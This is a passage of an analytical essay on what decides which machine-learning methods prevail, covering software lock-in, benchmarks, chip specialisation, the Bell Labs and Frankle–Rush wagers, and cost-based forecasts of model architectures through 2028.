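Software comes closest to the QWERTY case because its parts depend on one another and it does not wear out. Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* gives the example of letting programmers refer to the dimensions of their data by name instead of by position. This is hard to try in a programming language because the underlying GPU code expects data in a fixed order, and nobody has much reason to rewrite that code because no popular language needs the change. The paper's abstract describes such systems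 as "stuck in a local basin" where old benchmarks keep running faster and new ideas get harder to explore.

How much poor software support matters depends on the size of the project. Suppose an unusual method runs at an eighth of the speed it could because standard software doesn't suit it, and a specialist could fix that for $100,000. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, hiring the specialist saves money only if the project would need more than about 5,700 GPU-hours with the faster code. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reports that Meta used about 1.72 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 2 model. Running at an eighth of the speed would have added about $30 million to the bill, so Meta would have hired the specialist. A student testing an idea with 100 GPU-hours would put up with the slow code or, more likely, choose a different idea.

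The software barrier is therefore highest for new methods that nobody has yet tested at scale. The people who might produce promising results with these methods can't afford to remove the barrier, and large companies that can afford it have little reason to do so until somebody produces such results.

### Benchmarks and fashion

How researchers measure success may also affect which methods they follow. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked 55 models by their scores on only some of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. Across the 70 possible choices of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

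A researcher's model could thus rank as the "best" because of the tasks somebody else chose. But the models in this test were fairly similar, many of them variants of the transformer, so small changes could easily reorder them. The choice of tasks would have to matter much more to explain a change of method like the one in 2012, when AlexNet's error rate was about 11 percentage points below the runner-up's.

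Translation offers a harder test, because neural networks won on a benchmark that may have favoured the systems they beat. Saphra and colleagues note that the benchmark, BLEU, counts matching phrases, and that critics had long suspected it of favouring phrase-based translation systems.

Dotan and Milli (2020) argued in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that a method's rise changes the standards for judging methods. As neural networks spread, researchers paid more attention to tests with plentiful data and computing, where neural networks do best. Dotan and Milli considered this a choice of values as well as a technical one, since such tests favour organisations that can afford large computers. Their evidence is mainly historical and philosophical, but the mechanism fits the budget calculations of Bottou and Bousquet, in which the better method depends on the time limit,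 so whoever sets the usual budget for a test partly decides which method wins.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson used interviews and computational analysis to trace the field's concentration on ever larger networks back to the late 1980s. After open-ended AI research disappointed its funders, the US government began to reward measurable progress on shared data sets. Koch and Peterson argue that this made progress fast and easy to verify but discouraged work on anything that did not quickly raise a score.

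Their account explains why so few researchers explore alternatives, but not why neural networks in particular won. A field that rewards accuracy would also concentrate on one method if that method were the most accurate. Benchmarks can also end a fashion. Neural networks were unpopular with reviewers in the 2000s, and a single contest result in 2012 did more to change that than years of argument. The system mainly disadvantages methods that need years of improvement before they can compete.

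### What happened when prices changed

When prices change, the winning method should change too if cost decides, but the old method should survive if lock-in does. Machine translation is a good test because statistical systems were well established, with a decade of development, good free software, trained researchers and possibly a favourable benchmark. Saphra and colleagues report that once GPUs had made neural networks affordable, neural systems took over the annual translation contests within about two years. Google switched in 2016, and research on the older method quickly faded. Recurrent networks then lost to transformers almost as fast, although they too had plenty of software built for them.

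These cases are strong evidence against lock-in to a particular method, but they provide little evidence about lock-in to matrix multiplication, because each change moved the field towards methods that use more of it. Its price has fallen throughout, so we would expect it to stay dominant whether the cause was cost or lock-in. A better test would be a long period in which matrix multiplication became more expensive relative to other operations. The memory shortage of 2026 is not such a test, because it raised the price of memory instead.

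Chip design makes the two explanations even harder to separate. When a method is popular, manufacturers build chips for it, which makes it cheaper to run and therefore more popular. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such specialisation speeds up progress on methods that suit the chips but may narrow the choice of methods too early. In 2030, transformers might be the cheapest method to run only because people spent the 2020s designing chips for them.

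Specialised chips are also a risky investment. Hooker cites figures of $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop a new chip, which must then stay useful for more than three years to be worth building. A manufacturer that started in late 2020 would have had to guess what models would look like in 2026. Matrix multiplication would have been a safe guess, but full attention in every layer would not, because several leading developers have since replaced much of it. Yazdanbakhsh gave a similar warning in 2025 and called for chips that remain programmable after manufacture. This risk should keep most chips fairly general, which limits how firmly they can lock in one design.

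### If larger models stop paying

Lock-in matters most if the current method has little room left to improve. Hooker saw signs of this in 2020. The image network Inception V4 had nearly twice as many weights as Inception V3 (41.1 million against 21.8 million), but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) went further, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance had become highly uncertain, with smaller models often outperforming much larger ones.

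Small models that beat older large ones are good evidence that better data and training can substitute for size, but weaker evidence that size has stopped helping, since the same improvements usually make large models better too. Diminishing returns are also part of the scaling laws. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 1,700 times as much computing. If computing grew 4.1-fold a year, reaching that level would take a little over five years. If it only doubled every two years, in line with its falling price, it would take more than 21.

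Large models therefore depend on growing budgets. If spending levelled off, a method that used a different resource would have a much better chance, provided someone had already developed it far enough to use.

### AI-written code and the cost of trying alternatives

AI systems that write fast GPU code could make that development cheaper. In the earlier example, a specialist's fee of $100,000 ruled out custom code for any project under 5,700 GPU-hours. If an AI system could do the same job for $1,000, the threshold would fall to about 57 GPU-hours, which a student could afford.

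In 2019, Barham and Isard found that an automatic tool could produce faster GPU code for one capsule operation than they had written by hand. The search took about 17 minutes, although a complete network needs many such operations. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs. It made one part of Gemini's training software 23% faster by changing how a matrix multiplication was divided up. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve could reduce such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

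AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement, which is worth a great deal to Google, was to the established method, and large developers will use AI-written code there first. But the established method already has well-tuned code, so it has less to gain. An unusual method that starts out eight times too slow could gain far more in relative terms, so making code easier to write should narrow the gap between them.

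It is unclear whether this has happened by late 2026. Developers have tried many new kinds of attention since 2025, and each needs its own GPU code, but the companies building these models also employ specialists who could have written it by hand. The leading models still rely on large matrix multiplications. Better code also can't change the chip. Nvidia's H100 has separate circuits for matrix multiplication, which do roughly 7 to 15 times as many operations per second as its general-purpose circuits, depending on the precision of the numbers. A method that can't use the matrix circuits would have to use correspondingly less arithmetic to compete on price, or attract enough customers to pay for its own chip.

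## 1995 to 2027: forecasts of which method would win

If cost and tractability decide which methods win, people who understand both should be able to predict the winners. Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik were well placed to try. Jackel headed the Bell Labs group that built the LeNet networks, Vapnik worked there on SVMs, and both co-authored the 1995 comparison of digit classifiers. In March 1995 they made two bets about neural networks, each for a dinner, and each man lost one.

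### The Bell Labs bets

Jackel bet that by March 2000 there would be a theory, with clear conditions and limits on the error, explaining why large neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that there would not, and added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by March 2005 nobody would be using neural networks like those of 1995, and Jackel bet against him. According to darktonystark's *Support Vector Machines*, Yann LeCun was the witness.

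Jackel lost the bet about theory. By 2000 theorists had partial results, for instance that a network with many weights can still work on new examples if the weights stay small, but they could not explain the networks people used. The question stayed open long afterwards. The Alignment Forum post *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say* describes how Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that standard networks could memorise large quantities of randomly labelled data. A network that can fit random labels is complex enough to overfit, so simplicity can't explain why it does well on real ones.

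Vapnik lost the bet about whether people would still use neural networks in 2005, so each man owed the other a dinner. Bell Labs' networks went into service at Wachovia Bank in 1995, and the technology eventually processed 20% of the cheques written in the United States, according to *Deep Learning* (Muller, 2018). In a 2004 handout, Vapnik himself listed neural networks beside SVMs and boosting as algorithms that can generalise from data with very many features.

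The 1995 paper had predicted that the advantage of neural networks in speed and memory would grow with the size of the data. Vapnik had co-written it, so he was betting against his own forecast. He may have thought that good theory would matter more than speed and memory. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reported that he acknowledged the impressive results of deep learning but still thought it had the flavour of brute force, which he associated with the devil. He was objecting to how networks succeed, which gave no reason to expect them to fail once computing became cheap.

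### Two explanations for the wrong forecasts

Geoffrey Hinton showed students the record of the bets in a 2012 online lecture. He said that by the late 1990s, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation because they believed it could not make good use of several layers. Hinton instead blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small. He said people had also started training with weights so small that the corrections shrank to almost nothing as they passed back through the layers.

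His figures are about right for photographs. The ImageNet contest had 1.2 million pictures, 170 times as many as the 7,064 digits in Bell Labs' earlier collection, but only 20 times as many as in MNIST. If computing power per euro grew a hundredfold per decade, the lower of the rates that Cireşan and colleagues gave, it grew about 2,500-fold between 1995 and 2012.

LeCun gives a different explanation. He told Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, that neural networks already worked very well in the 1990s, and that researchers dropped them because kernel methods were easier to analyse. Company politics also contributed. When AT&T split up in 1996, the researchers, the engineers who turned their work into products, and the patents on convolutional networks went to three different companies. Nobody at the company that got the patents knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun worked mainly on image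 compression for the next five years.

Speed also had little effect on reviewers. LeCun's team submitted a paper on a convolutional network to a 2012 computer vision conference. The network labelled every pixel in a picture, matched or beat the best earlier accuracy, and was fifty times as fast as the runner-up, but all three reviews were very negative. According to LeCun, the conference would not accept neural network papers in 2012, but by 2014 it accepted only papers that used them.

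Both men spent their careers on neural networks, so neither is neutral. Their accounts are compatible if they apply to different tasks. Networks could read cheques in the 1990s, but computers were too slow to train one on a million photographs. LeCun's experience suggests that a forecast based on costs should be about what practitioners will use, since researchers may ignore a large cost advantage for years.

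### The Frankle and Rush wager

Two other researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet that falls due on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on that day, and Rush wins if not. The bet was still open in early December 2026.

Rush made the bet because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and optimistic that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. By October 2022 he expected to lose. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that a developer training a very large model has to plan years ahead, secure computing power and build the software, and so will avoid major design changes even if a better design exists. He also thought that chips built for transformers could make alternatives harder to explore.

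Frankle's reasons are more about the transformer's design. According to redpointai's summary of an interview with him, researchers proposed many small changes to the transformer after 2017, yet most models still closely followed the original. He took this as a sign that the transformer's designers had found a "sweet spot".

Forecasters have favoured Frankle, by very different margins. will_aldred and elifland asked on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) whether transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on the day the wager falls due. The estimate rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people trade with play money, Frankle's probability of winning was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Only 19 people had contributed to the 98% estimate, and traders have little reason to correct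 a play-money price. The gap may also reflect doubt about what counts as "Transformer-like".

The wager's one-sentence proposition does not settle which models count as transformers. A trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba and was told that they count, but by someone who was betting on Frankle. Rush was unsure about diffusion models built from attention layers, and told Potts that he would have to discuss them with Frankle.

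A separate Manifold question, about the first artificial general intelligence, has a stricter rule. It counts a model as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space layers such as Mamba do not. Kimi K3, which has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, would therefore be a transformer, but would not be if Mamba layers replaced the linear-attention ones. This distinction is rather arbitrary, because a state-space layer can be rewritten as a form of linear attention.

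Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to settling the wager. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had collected 102 language-model designs by September 2026, but the companies with the strongest models do not publish theirs. A company that had replaced attention would have good reason to keep quiet. Public signs suggest these companies are still looking for a successor. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google to lead OpenAI's research on model design. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he would bet on a new design that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs.

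Frankle will very probably win the bet on an ordinary reading of its terms. Most new designs from 2025 and 2026 keep some full or sparse attention, and no published model without any attention leads the main language benchmarks. If Rush insisted on proof about the closed models, though, nobody outside the companies could provide it.

### A forecasting procedure

Rush also remarked to Potts that it would be a real coincidence if the design that runs fastest on today's hardware were also the smartest. A forecaster who takes that seriously can start from costs. The argument so far suggests five steps:

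1. Find the binding constraint for a particular group of users, by asking which resource would reduce their errors most if they had twice as much of it.
2. Project how the prices of computing, memory, data and labour will change relative to one another.
3. Compare how the cost of each method grows with the number of examples, the size of the model or the length of the input.
4. Add the cost of switching, including new software, retraining and staff.
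5. Put a price on errors. If one method's lead in accuracy is worth more than any likely difference in cost, predict that method and ignore the rest.

The next three tests apply these steps to what people knew in 1995, 2006 and 2017.

### 1995: labels were scarce

Most people with a classification problem in 1995 had a few thousand labelled examples and no specialist. They were limited mainly by labels and skilled labour, so a forecaster would have chosen SVMs for them. Banks and post offices had to read millions of digits, so running costs mattered more, which favoured neural networks. Both forecasts would have been right, and anyone who made the one about banks would have correctly sided with Jackel in the bet about use.

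Accuracy would not have changed either choice, because the best methods at Bell Labs all had error rates of about 1%. Jackel later found this unsurprising, and Muller quotes him as saying that the researchers were all using variants of the same learning principles because everyone talked to Vapnik. The similar results were therefore weak evidence that the methods would be equally accurate on photographs.

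The growth rates favoured networks in the long run. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they would be about 100 times as fast after ten years. A network of the same size could then train on six million images in the time that training on MNIST took in 1995, while an SVM with quadratic training time could train on only 600,000.

This advantage would matter only once somebody had millions of labelled images. Bell Labs had started with about 300 digits in the second half of the 1980s and had 60,000 by 1994, a 200-fold increase in less than ten years. Another 200-fold increase at the same rate would have produced 12 million images by about 2004. ImageNet reached 11 million in 2010, so this crude extrapolation from one laboratory would have been only about six years early. The forecaster would have been lucky to come that close, because they could not have known that online crowd workers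 would make the labelling affordable.

The forecaster would have been wrong about running time. SVMs seemed certain to fall further behind as data sets grew, but within three years Burges had removed most of the speed gap with a better algorithm. The procedure also does not address Jackel's bet about theory. It can compare only existing methods, so nobody could have used it to predict the success of random forests or XGBoost.

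### 2006: the wrong price for arithmetic

By 2006 Platt and Joachims had published training times for SVMs, and web companies were collecting more data than they could process. A forecaster would have expected exact kernel methods to be used less on large data sets, and they were. For tabular data, trees were the obvious choice because they took little compute, and they kept their lead until 2025.

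The winning method was much harder to predict for photographs. Exact kernel methods scaled too poorly to handle millions of pictures, but linear models with hand-designed features were still feasible. SVMs using such features won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. No one could have predicted from computing requirements alone that a convolutional network would win in 2012 by 11 percentage points.

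The forecaster would also have underestimated how much graphics processors would speed up training. Chellapilla and colleagues had just measured a speed-up of about four times, while Cireşan's team reached 40 times by 2010. If the speed-up had stayed at four, training AlexNet would have taken about 55 days instead of five or six. One run would still have been possible, but few teams could have improved a design by trial and error at that speed.

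Even the people rebuilding the field misjudged what was holding it back, so a forecaster who consulted the best-informed researchers in 2006 would probably have got the wrong answer. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio believed deep networks would need preliminary training on unlabelled data, one layer at a time. They were surprised that better units, proper normalisation and a few other tricks made this unnecessary.

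### 2017: the easiest call

The transformer was an easy choice in 2017 because it translated more accurately than recurrent networks and took less computing to train. Computing power was the limiting factor for large language tasks, and graphics processors were improving fastest at the matrix multiplications the transformer relied on. Switching also took little work. From about 2014 to 2018, Rush told Potts, one could write a state-of-the-art software library in about 500 lines of code. A forecaster would have expected transformers to replace recurrent networks in translation, and they soon did.

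The computation needed for attention grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of tokens. This suggested that developers would eventually want a way to share information between positions that needs less computation for texts of many thousands of tokens. Many adopted one in 2025 and 2026, but the *n*² formula could not be used to predict when, and FlashAttention helped to postpone the change.

Two developments would have surprised the forecaster. First, spending on training grew far faster than the price of computing fell, so growth rates mattered sooner than prices alone implied. Second, transformers spread to images and tables. In 2017, Rush thought they were obviously useful for translation, but he told Potts that he could not have foreseen how important they would become in other areas.

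| Year | Right | Wrong | No forecast possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | SVMs for small data sets; networks still reading cheques in 2005 | SVMs fall further behind in running cost | The bet about theory; random forests and boosted trees |
| 2006 | Exact kernels lose ground on large data sets; trees keep tabular data | Graphics processors speed up networks only about fourfold | The winner on photographs |
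| 2017 | Transformers replace recurrent networks in translation; long texts lead to cheaper attention | Training budgets grow mainly because computing gets cheaper | Transformers spread to images and tables |

The score of six right, three wrong and four impossible is flattering, because anyone who sets such a test afterwards already knows which facts mattered. The correct forecasts were also among the easier ones, and the table has no forecast for the most important event of the period, the success of neural networks on photographs.

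A fairer comparison is with the simplest forecast, that the current leader will still lead in about ten years. In 2006, that forecast would have been right about tree-based methods but wrong about kernel methods in research. It would also have been wrong about recurrent networks in translation in 2017. Forecasts based on cost did better, but on too few cases to prove much.

### The games market

Forecasts of relative prices depend on industries that may have nothing to do with machine learning, such as the games market that paid for graphics cards. Steinkraus and colleagues recognised in 2005 that the cards could be used for machine learning, but the cards were already on sale by then. A forecaster in 1995 would have had to predict the games market, the design of its chips and Nvidia's decision to make them programmable. Investors were still not convinced after 2005, and Nvidia's share price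 had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, partly because of the financial crisis.

A forecast that overlooked graphics processors would mainly have been wrong about the date. If computing improves a hundredfold per decade, a 40-fold speed-up equals about eight years of progress. Without graphics processors, training AlexNet for the same money might not have been possible until about 2020. A richer laboratory could have done it sooner by spreading the work over many ordinary processors, as Google did with its cat pictures. Forecasters could therefore have predicted the direction of the change from growth rates, but its timing depended on the games market.

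A forecaster can allow for uncertainty about the future price of arithmetic by considering a range of prices. If the same method wins whether arithmetic becomes ten or a thousand times cheaper, the forecast is fairly safe. Otherwise, the forecast should state a condition, such as "networks will win if arithmetic becomes at least 100 times cheaper".

### When any winner can look cheap

A more serious objection is that "cost" can be stretched to fit any outcome. SVMs won when labour was scarce, neural networks won when arithmetic was cheap, and trees stayed ahead on tabular data because they needed fewer examples, which cost money. Even when reviewers rejected a network fifty times as fast as its nearest rival, a determined defender could count the effort of learning about unfamiliar methods as a cost that was too high for them.

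Explaining a method's win by a cost picked after the result is known proves little, because the winner would usually have the lowest cost of at least one kind even if costs had no influence. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two methods is lower on each of the five main costs. The winner will be lower on at least one of them in 31 cases out of 32. With four methods, also ranked at random, the winner will be lowest on at least one in about 76% of cases.

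A forecast of which method will win can be tested only if its terms are fixed beforehand. The forecaster must name the users and the task, and measure which resource limits those users. The forecast needs a published source for prices, a measured growth rate for each method, and the cost of switching. It also needs the cost of errors, so that nobody can later blame a failed forecast on differences in accuracy. Finally, it needs a date, a definition of each method that an outsider can check, and an observation that would count as failure. The Frankle and Rush wager has a date but lacks a checkable definition.

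Comparing different users at the same time is another test of the cost explanation. If costs matter, people who face different prices should choose different methods, even though they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. Latent Space (2024) reports that the developers of RWKV, a recurrent language model, shipped it to 1.5 billion Windows computers for Microsoft features that have to save energy. Data centres were mostly running transformers at the time. This fits the cost explanation, though the number of computers that received the model is weak evidence of how much people used it. The explanation would be in doubt if laptops and data centres settled on the same design even where another used half the energy for the same accuracy.

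### Forecasts from late 2026

Memory has become more expensive, and along with computing it now limits developers of models with very long contexts. That limit and the growth of the key–value cache both favour designs that store less.

Switching has also become much cheaper than Rush expected in 2022. *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?* (Zancato, 2026) describes Priming, a technique that reuses a trained transformer's weights in a more efficient design. Priming costs less than 1% of the original training and lets the model handle up to twice as much work in the same time. If the original training cost $100 million (an assumed figure), the conversion would cost less than $1 million. Doubling the speed would halve the cost of running the model, so the conversion would pay for itself by the time the unconverted model would have cost $2 million to run.

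The differences in accuracy seem small enough for costs to matter. Ai2, an American research institute, compared its Olmo Hybrid model with a transformer, token by token. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, as well as words that depend on keeping track of what is happening, such as pronouns that refer to a particular person. Its advantage almost disappeared on words that repeated earlier text exactly, which a transformer can look up. This is a reason to keep some attention layers, so hybrids are more likely to win than models with no attention.

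Two conditional forecasts follow.

Suppose a gigabyte of server memory costs at least as much at the end of 2028 as it does now. More than half of the open-weight models released that year with over 100 billion weights and a million-token context should then store less than 10 KB of cache per token, which anyone can calculate from their published designs. For comparison, the test model of Lai and colleagues stores 84 KB and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 0.89 KB. A correct forecast would only weakly support the cost explanation, because developers were already shrinking their caches before the shortage. A large fall in memory prices would allow a better test, since developers should then have less reason to compress the cache further.

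If doubling the amount of fresh text reduces prediction loss more than doubling the computing does, at the scale of the largest open-weight models, developers should train on the same text many times. They should also keep using autoregressive models rather than switch to masked diffusion, which seems to learn no better from scarce text and costs more to run. The forecast fails if, by the end of 2028, the most accurate open-weight language model is a masked diffusion model that costs more per answer than its best autoregressive rival. If generated text relieves the shortage first, the condition is not met, and the forecast should count as void rather than as a success.
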